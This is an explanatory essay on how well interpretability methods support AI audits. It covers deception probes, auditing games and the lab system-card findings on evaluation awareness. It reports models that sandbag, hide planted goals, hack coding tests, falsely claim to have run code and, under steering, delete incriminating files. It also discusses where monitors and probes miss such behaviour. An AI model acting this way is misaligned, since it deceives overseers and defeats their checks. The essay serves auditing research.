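Confidence intervals don't show whether other explanations predict the same score. Those explanations may still make different predictions about a new jailbreak, and that is when an auditor needs to know which one is right.

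### Flexible maps can fit random networks

Researchers often use **causal abstraction** to test whether a network implements an algorithm. They look for a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Then they change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of changes for which the outputs agree.

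Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
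- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

If, roughly speaking, the activations at each layer identify the input completely, a flexible enough map between the network and the algorithm can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, computes the algorithm's answer, and supplies an activation that makes the network give that answer. Researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performed.

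Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. They used the same kind of name task as Makelov and colleagues, with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start.

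Flexible maps also changed where a variable appeared to be. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third. This difference vanished with non-linear maps. A claim that the network stores a variable in its early layers therefore depends on the type of map.

The maps behind these matches failed on the name task when the training and test sentences used different names, which suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check on flexible maps. However, passing it doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, because Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction also worked on new names.

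### Is there still one true explanation?

A realist would reply that a network performs one definite computation, so there must be one correct account of it. Finding thousands of accounts that pass the tests, they would say, shows only that the tests are too easy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the realist aim of finding that one correct account to mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

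The reply is partly convincing. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to show that any parts it leaves out don't matter. This would probably eliminate many of the 85 XOR circuits, since the team tested each one with the rest of the network deleted. But the 159 algorithm matches had already passed intervention tests, and Sutter and colleagues' maps passed similar tests on random networks. To exclude these, a realist also has to restrict which maps are allowed. Allowing only linear maps, for example, assumes that networks store information linearly. The success of a linear map can't by itself prove that assumption, because the test excluded the alternatives.

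If removing a direction lowers refusals on 400 prompts by 30 percentage points, that result holds whether the direction represents refusal, harm or violence. A pragmatist might ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the model. That is enough when the differences between the explanations don't affect a decision. But an auditor who expects the same direction to reveal refusals of harmless requests needs to know whether it represents refusal or harm.

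Another common answer is to choose the simplest explanation, which helps somewhat. In Sutter and colleagues' largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress at the task, while one- and two-layer non-linear maps became perfect only later in training. So the map's simplicity helped distinguish a trained network from a random one. The team take this as an intuitive reason to favour linear representations, but say they can't justify it formally.

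Simplicity is less useful for choosing between explanations of the same trained network. Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one of their explanations, and they ask whether it would make sense to dismiss an entirely different one because it uses one more neuron. Which explanation is simpler can also depend on whether one counts all the features or only those active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe a network whose inputs are three shapes in three colours. A dictionary with a feature for each colour and each shape needs six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with a feature for each combination needs nine, but only one is active. Sparse autoencoder training rewards having fewer features active at once, so it can favour "blue square" over "blue" and "square".

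### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that can't be broken down further. They compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. In one comparison, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features (43%) had no close match among the smaller one's 768. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts was only about 0.3.

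They then added features from the larger SAE to the smaller one. Features without a close match in the smaller SAE tended to make the reconstruction of the activations more accurate, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Features with a match tended to make it less accurate, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. The team used these effects to choose the cutoff for a match, which was a cosine similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so the share of missing features depends on the model and the cutoff. Between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a match at 0.7, so most of the mismatch between the larger and smaller SAEs comes from their difference in size.

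A larger dictionary could simply include more features from the same basic set. The team's other experiment is harder to reconcile with a single set of basic features. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features to test whether those directions were sums of simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

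However, the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so much of "Einstein" remains after subtracting "scientist" and "German". The experiment shows that many features have recognisable components, but not that these are the model's real units. An auditor studying deception faces the same choice of dictionary size, since deception might be one feature in a small SAE and several in a larger one. If a conclusion holds at only one dictionary size, the claim needs to include that size.

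### Back to individual neurons?

Using neurons avoids this choice because they are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary or pick its size. Most researchers turned away from neurons because many seem to respond to unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view by estimating that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function. A month later, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

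How impressive these findings are depends on whether one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Cammarata's estimate does. A neuron that is positive on legal text and negative on recipes responds to one concept on each side, but to two as a whole. If 90% of *sides* responded to one concept and the two sides were independent, only 81% of neurons would respond to one concept per side, and many of those could still combine two unrelated concepts.

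Whether a neuron has a "main" job also depends on the threshold. A neuron with 70% of its activity on legal text has one under a majority rule, but not under a rule that requires 95%. Anthropic's criterion concerns what a neuron contributes *at once*, so a neuron that responds to contracts in one document and to cricket in another could pass, even though its meaning changes with the context. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something like this in BERT, where single neurons had clear patterns that differed between datasets.

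In that study, random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons. An estimate of 90% would therefore be stronger evidence about neurons in particular if random directions scored much lower under the same criterion. There is also some evidence that neurons aren't the right units. In Sutter and colleagues' small network, maps that used individual neurons generally matched the algorithms less well than linear maps, which can combine neurons. Even if the neurons are understandable, there might be no deception neuron, because the model could represent deception using hundreds of neurons that each do something simpler.

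### How often do papers address the rivals?

Evidence singles out one explanation only if certain conditions hold. In a patching study, for example, the patch must not activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call these conditions identification assumptions and want papers to state them. None of the ten well-known papers they checked had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation score, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without separating the score from these assumptions, and three more did so in part. The two that did not were studies of how such methods fail, one of them by Makelov and colleagues.

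Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. They then had two people code 30 papers. Again, none was marked as having a section on identification assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a validation score, depending on how the team resolved disagreements between the coders.

The coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract rarely shows whether a paper has a given section, so finding no such section in 30 papers adds little to the result from the first ten. Abstracts are also short, so some of the 19 to 26 papers may separate a score from the assumptions behind it only in the main text.

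Agreement between the coders was low on both questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a validation score. Lin and Liu therefore describe the range of 19 to 26 as a moderately reliable pattern, not as an estimate of how common the practice is.

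## How often do the methods find what is known to be there?

Nobody has a full list of what a trained language model represents, so we can't count the mistakes a method makes when it is applied to such a model. If a probe flags 30 of 1,000 transcripts as deceptive, its error rate depends on how many of those 30, and how many of the other 970, are actually deceptive.

Researchers test their methods on cases where they know the answer. **Planted ground truth** is a property they build into a test model so that they can check a method's answers. The **detection rate**, or recall, is the share of planted cases that the method finds. The **false-positive rate** is the share of cases without the planted property that the method wrongly flags.

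### Where known answers come from

The most exact answers come from networks whose circuit the researcher chose. A tool called Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. However, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that results on these networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues made more realistic networks for *InterpBench* (2024) by training them to follow a chosen algorithm. Their training method also stops components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. Otherwise, a network might also compute the answer elsewhere, and a method that found this second circuit would appear to be wrong.

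To test audits, researchers more often use a **model organism**, an ordinary language model trained further until it has a hidden goal or behaviour. They know what the model does but not which activations are responsible, so they can check whether an audit finds the behaviour but not whether it finds the right circuit.

Other tests use transcripts labelled honest or deceptive. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so the labels depend on evidence of what the model believes. For example, researchers may ask a question in a neutral setting first, then count a different answer under pressure as a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only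 lies that some method has caught, which probably makes measured detection rates too high.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a property in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models (the networks that score a model's answers during training). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found it.

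Three of the four teams succeeded, which showed that such an audit can work, but that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams also studied the same model, and the game included no harmless models that they might have wrongly accused.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on five models. Two were sandbagging, or doing worse on tests than they could. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three harmless models. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 they would get by tossing a coin for each model.

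Probes for deception flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tasks, but they also reacted to the double negatives. Training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models to estimate detection rates.

### Benchmarks with many planted behaviours

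AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in four versions. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and listed ten guesses after each audit. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

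The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary chat. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many passages for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit overall. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because it produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

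The agent sometimes failed even when a tool had found something useful. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Its SAE features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

The benchmark doesn't measure false positives, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. Cooney and colleagues' results suggest that this omission matters. They asked the original Llama 3.3 70B, which had no planted behaviour, 40 questions about each of four AuditBench behaviours. It falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each behaviour.

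Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) tested 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed, so if an audit fails on one of the other six, the method may not be at fault.

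*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools reveal anything that questioning a model would not. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. When models explained their rule truthfully, no tool did better than asking the model. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

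### How well do probes detect deception?

A probe gives each response a score, and the user flags responses that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest responses, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that linear probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. They trained the probes on pairs of examples in which prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of *tokens* in ordinary conversations would exceed it, although the claim was about 1% of *responses*. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on one set of role-playing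 scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

Many papers report only the AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds, including ones that would produce too many false alarms in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results in agents' work had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

Probes also do much worse on some kinds of lie than on others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. One linear probe had an AUC of 0.84 when the model was trying to convince someone of a falsehood about itself, such as that it was human. When the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the AUC was 0.13, so the probe usually scored honest answers as *more* deceptive than lies. Random labelling errors can't explain this result, because they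 would pull the AUC towards 0.5. A probe trained on the same kind of denial reached about 0.95, so the activations contained information that distinguished these lies from honest answers.

A probe's performance also depends on the instructions in its training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the text that sets up the model's role.

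Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms to deny hidden behaviours or beliefs, and checked that the models' written reasoning acknowledged them. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only 0.52 on the models trained to lie. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe therefore still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two.

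Newer probes do better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts, most adapted from existing datasets. On one set of tests in which agents secretly pursued a second task, their best probe had an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. With one of the three largest models, the probe also caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps at a 1% false-positive rate. But the team set each threshold on the same honest steps it used to count false positives, so the rate on new data could be higher than 1%.

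They also tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was above 0.90 for five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two more. This test was probably easier than the earlier one, because the team kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged. Access to activations may not have helped the probes much, since comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying gave a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the main probe.

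On the eighth model, which underperforms at mathematics, the AUC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks, so its denial would not be a lie. In support, they found that the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But Cooney and colleagues had found that models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. Both could be right if the model believes it has the goal only in some contexts. Still, researchers need independent evidence that a statement was wrongly labelled a lie before they excuse a probe for missing it, because otherwise they could explain away any failure.

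### Are planted properties easier to find than natural ones?

The main objection to these tests is that planted properties may be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this objection with evidence from 33 model organisms. Training a model on one narrow behaviour shifted its activations even on unrelated text, and an AI agent could often identify the behaviour from that shift. The paper calls these signals "artificially strong" compared with what ordinary training would leave.

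Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used several methods to plant the same quirks in models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. The models within each group showed the quirk about equally often. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was 10.8% when the team mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, and 16.3% for new models that had learned the quirk only by imitating the first models.

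The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. But the differences are large enough that a detection rate from one training recipe is weak evidence about the rate for another. In AuditBench, the agent's success rate also varied by type of model. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest.

Planting a property can also make it harder to find, because narrow training can damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, which translates activations into words. The logit lens recovered quirks better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Szablewski's team had also trained the models in different ways, so the correlation doesn't show that the damage itself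 hid the quirks.

The same study found similar damage in a sample of the Pando models. This weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that a method that fails in their simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. The argument holds only if their setting is easier than a real audit, and a damaged model might not be easier to audit.

A few test cases use knowledge that researchers did not plant. Several Chinese models give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, so they seem to know the facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that these models could judge the truth of their own answers almost as well as an uncensored model could. Linear probes trained on unrelated data were about as accurate.

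Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had AUCs of at least 0.98 on such answers in all but the smallest model. This is some evidence that natural dishonesty need not be harder to detect than planted dishonesty. However, the researchers tested only answers that a judge had rated extremely deceptive or fully truthful, leaving out half-truths. Censorship may also be quite different from a model hiding a goal of its own.

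### What "we found no sign of it" can mean

When a method has low recall, failing to find a representation is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A report of a negative finding therefore needs to include the method's recall, which is itself uncertain.

Suppose a team plants 20 hidden behaviours and its method finds 18, or 90%. The usual formula for the standard error gives a 95% interval of 77% to 103%, but a detection rate can't exceed 100%. An **exact interval** avoids this problem by using the probabilities of each possible count. If the true detection rate were 68.3%, the team would find 18 or more only 2.5% of the time. If it were 98.8%, the team would find 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 68% to 99%, so the method could miss between 1% and 32% of cases.

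Suppose the method raises no false alarms in 300 trials on clean models. If its true false-positive rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The true rate could therefore still be nearly 1%. The 95% upper limit after n trials with no events is about 3/n, a result called the **rule of three**. (A two-sided interval like the one above would put the limit at 1.2%.) A rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a false alarm.

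The trials must also be independent. If the 300 responses came from 30 prompts and responses to the same prompt always agreed, the limit would be about 10%.

The same rule applies to an audit that finds nothing. If a probe flags none of n transcripts and its detection rate is d, the share of transcripts that contain deception could still be as high as about 3/(n × d). For 300 transcripts, the limits are:

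| Detection rate | Highest share of deceptive transcripts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 90% (18 of 20 found) | 1.1% |
| 68% (the lower limit for 18 of 20) | 1.5% |
| 19% (the AgentDecept probe at 1% false positives) | 5.3% |
| 2% | 50% |

Detection rates can be as low as 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in this setting. Whether or not that is correct, an auditor who used the probe only with the free-customer prompt would have missed nearly all of the denials.

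A deception probe can also miss a dangerous model because the model isn't lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared two equally hostile models, one that hid its hostility and one that rationalised it. In the layers where the probes worked best, they flagged the first model 96% of the time and the second 21% of the time, less often than they flagged an honest model (33%).

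An auditor could replace "we found no sign of deception" with: "The probe flagged none of 300 independent agent transcripts. At the same threshold, it caught 18 of 20 planted lies in similar transcripts (95% interval 68% to 99%). Up to about 1.5% of transcripts could therefore contain lies of this kind." The words "of this kind" are necessary because the test with planted lies didn't measure the detection rate for other types.

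### When a feature is missing from the dictionary

A model may represent deception even if an auditor searches an SAE's dictionary for a deception feature and finds none. SAEs can miss rare features, as the tests on artificial data showed, or split a concept among narrower ones. A language model may also have given the right feature the wrong description.

The concept may also lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested this by planting three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The team used a dictionary of features from other models that had none of these objectives. They subtracted everything the dictionary could reconstruct from each activation, then trained a new SAE on what remained. On average, the new SAE's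 features were 5 to 22 times as active on transcripts that showed the objective as on matched ones that did not. Suppressing these features strongly enough removed the planted behaviour completely and left the matched answers unaffected.

The team already knew which prompts would bring out each objective, so it could train the new SAE on the right transcripts. A real auditor might not know which prompts to use. But for a concept named in advance, such as deception, the auditor can train a probe on the activations without relying on the dictionary. Planting the concept in a copy of the model would also show whether any feature in the dictionary responds to it.

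## How do AI labs report what they find inside their models?

AI labs usually publish a **system card** with each new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Since 2025, Anthropic has included findings about activations in some of its cards. Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so outside researchers can't repeat these tests and have to judge a finding by what the card discloses about samples, controls and failures.

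Many of these findings concern **evaluation awareness**, meaning that a model treats its situation as a test, whether or not it says so. Labs test for dangerous behaviour with honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model the chance to do something wrong. In one, company emails reveal that an AI assistant has broken the rules and could delete the evidence during that night's maintenance without leaving a record. A model that behaves well only because it takes the scenario for a test may behave worse in a real company.

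### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to use mechanistic interpretability methods. The team compared an early version of the model with the finished one to see which SAE features had become more active on honeypots. They picked out four and labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The last is active on discussions of AI risk and on text from the online communities that write about it.

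They then assembled 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness:

- The four features above.
- Six more SAE features, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The team found these less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test.
- Four directions from pairs of prompts. For one of these, the team took the model's activation on a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and subtracted its activation on a sentence announcing a real one.

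For each direction, the researchers steered the model the opposite way at every token. They counted how many responses mentioned a test and how many included a harmful or unauthorised action.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
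| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, steering with each of the 14 directions significantly reduced mentions of a test. As a control, the team steered along ten random SAE features, which reduced mentions less and never led to misbehaviour. The team concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly, but not only, because of evaluation awareness. Even with the most effective steering, it misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did without steering. Sonnet 4's unsteered rates were about 11% on the honeypots and over 40% on research sabotage.

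The team also checked whether the features predicted misbehaviour without steering. They used the early version of the model to collect ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots, because the finished version mentioned tests too often to leave enough responses that didn't. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, and less well when the team used only the activations on the prompt. Anthropic states that the features account for only a small part of the variation.

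Few research papers test a claim in this many ways. The team used random controls, tried several kinds of scenario, looked for the effect in unsteered behaviour and reported where they found none. They also discussed whether the results could instead arise because the directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, or because steering damaged the model's reasoning. They noted that even a real effect need not involve strategic deception, since recognising a test could just remind the model of its principles.

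But the samples are small. If steering led to misbehaviour on 9 of 100 honeypots, the exact 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%. Sonnet 4's rate of 11% is well inside that range, so the honeypot result doesn't show that the steered model behaves better than Sonnet 4. The research sabotage result is much stronger evidence that it does, since the steered model's rate of a few percent is far below Sonnet 4's 40%.

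The random controls also leave some room for doubt. If the 14 chosen directions were no different from the ten random ones, there would still be a 58% chance (14/24) that the most effective direction was among the 14. Counting the directions that had any effect is more informative. If seven of the 14 led to some misbehaviour and none of the ten random ones did, the probability of that split arising by chance would be about 1%. If only three of the 14 did, and still none of the random ones, it would be 18%.

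The random features used as controls had the same length as the chosen SAE features, but not as the four directions from prompt pairs, which the team scaled differently. The controls therefore don't show what steering equally strongly in an arbitrary direction would do. One of those four directions produced the card's most striking example, in which the steered model deletes the incriminating files. Anthropic adjusted the steering strengths by hand to get the largest effects that left the output coherent, and acknowledges that the field needs a more systematic method.

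The "fake or suspicious content" feature may represent suspicion in general rather than evaluation awareness. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to train on user data marked "do not use". When the team suppressed the feature, the model used the data, while noting that this violated the policy. A less suspicious model might be more compliant everywhere, including in real work. Researchers could test this by suppressing the feature while the model handles ordinary office tasks, some of which include a forged invoice. If the model stopped noticing forgeries, the feature would represent more than evaluation awareness.

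A drop in mentions of being tested doesn't prove that the model has stopped treating the scenario as a test. Steering more strongly, or at several layers, might eliminate these mentions. But the steering direction could be reducing the model's tendency to comment on its situation, in which case the model would still be aware of the test and that awareness would be harder to detect.

Anthropic got a different result when it repeated the experiment on a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Steering reduced mentions of tests but had little effect on misbehaviour. The company had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling honeypots, which might explain the difference. For Opus 4.6, it again found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the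 risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that evaluation awareness was METR's main concern about the alignment assessment, and that METR gave "Uncertain" as its level of agreement with the claim that the model can't hide misaligned goals.

### Monitoring many transcripts

By April 2026, Anthropic was also using features to search transcripts. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, describes the method. The team identified SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking (getting a reward without doing the intended task), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated system then sampled transcripts at intervals during training and flagged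 some of them. Anthropic used the same approach for Claude Opus 4.7 later that month.

This is a reasonable way to decide which transcripts to read, since nobody can read them all. But the system can only find concepts on its list, and a claim about how common deception is would also require knowing the features' recall.

Anthropic did publish one estimate of how common evaluation awareness is. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same outside summary, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit the team found internal signs that Mythos Preview considered it might be in a test. The summary also reports an increase of about 30% over Opus 4.6 in *written* comments about tests, which Anthropic attributed mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model words them.

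An estimate like 29% depends on the method's error rates as well as on the model. If a method detects a share d of the transcripts with evaluation awareness and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the true share q follows from

q = (observed share − f)/(d − f).

With invented error rates, an observed 29% could mean quite different things:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True share |
|---|---|---|
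| 90% | 10% | 24% |
| 60% | 5% | 44% |

Neither row is extreme for a deception probe. A confidence interval around 29% would not cover the difference between them. A lab could measure the error rates by training some copies of the model to treat certain scenarios as tests and others not to, then running the method on both.

### Explanations in ordinary language

Later in 2026, Anthropic replaced the fixed list of concepts with an AI investigator, itself a Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the method, which the company had also used for Claude Opus 5 in July. The investigator reads a transcript with the help of a **natural language autoencoder** (NLA), which takes the studied model's activation at one token and writes an explanation of it in ordinary language. The investigator looks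 for places where the explanations differ from what the model wrote or add to it.

Anthropic applied this to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. Claude grouped the findings into patterns and people reviewed them. The card lists ten patterns, including these:

- The model treats a scenario as a test, never mentions this, and behaves well.
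- It treats a scenario as a test of whether it will refuse, but complies anyway.
- It makes something up while representing it internally as made up.
- It writes at length about whether to take a harmful action that, according to the NLA, it has already decided on.

One example is a simulated conversation in which an emotionally dependent user talks with the model over many months. Nobody mentions testing, but the NLA's explanations at several tokens describe the exchange as a graded exercise. In another example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no tools for running code in that session. The NLA's explanation at the point where the model made this claim described it as inventing an account of an experiment.

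The second example is more convincing, because anyone with the transcript can confirm that the model ran nothing. The transcript shows that the statement was false, but not whether the model represented it as false when writing it. A language model writes the NLA's explanations, so they can include plausible details that aren't in the activation. The word "fabricated" in an explanation might reflect something the model represents, or it might be a good guess from the surrounding text. One control would be to run the NLA on sessions where the model tested its code and made similar statements about the results. If the explanations often described those statements as fabricated too, the browser game explanation would be weak evidence that the model represented its statement as false.

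The list of ten patterns is worded more confidently than the worked examples. In the list, the model "thinks" the environment is fake or "internally knows" that it made something up, while in the examples Anthropic writes that the explanations "suggested" or "indicated" such things. A reader who sees only the list may take the patterns for established facts about the model.

The card gives no rates for the ten patterns. This is partly appropriate because the patterns come from transcripts chosen for being unusual, and readers could easily mistake a percentage for the rate in ordinary use. But Anthropic concludes that the patterns are consistent with earlier models and don't indicate significant misalignment. Without counts, or results from a random sample of transcripts, outsiders have little basis for judging this conclusion.

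Anthropic reports its behavioural tests much more precisely. The averages from the main audit of Mythos 5.1 have 95% confidence intervals and are based on about 4,100 investigations per model. For a test of whether the model would copy a leaked solution without telling the user, Anthropic says some differences between models were not statistically significant because the sample was small. To look for sandbagging, the team had a model grade 500 transcripts from one set of dangerous-capability tests and 300 from another, and none scored above 1 out of 10. If the grader missed no cases and the transcripts were independent, the rule of three would put the true rates of sandbagging below 0.6% and 1%, respectively.

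This table compares what the two cards provide for different kinds of finding:

| Finding | Interval | Control | Rival explanations | Weak or negative results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering Sonnet 4.5 | Not in the text | Ten random features | Discussed | Reported, including no effect on financial crimes |
| Features in Sonnet 4.5 without steering | Not in the text | Guessing | Features may only reflect what the model has already written | Reported as weak |
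| NLA review of Mythos 5.1 | No rates given | None described | None described | No serious concern, but without a count |
| Behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 | 95% | Earlier models | A section on possible blind spots | Reported, including where the model got worse |

The NLA review is exploratory, so it's unfair to expect as much from it as from a measurement. Even so, Anthropic gave readers more to check a year earlier, in its Sonnet 4.5 card. Other labs and researchers could copy one practice from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two days after publication, the company added a dated list of changes, including a correction to its description of one figure's results.

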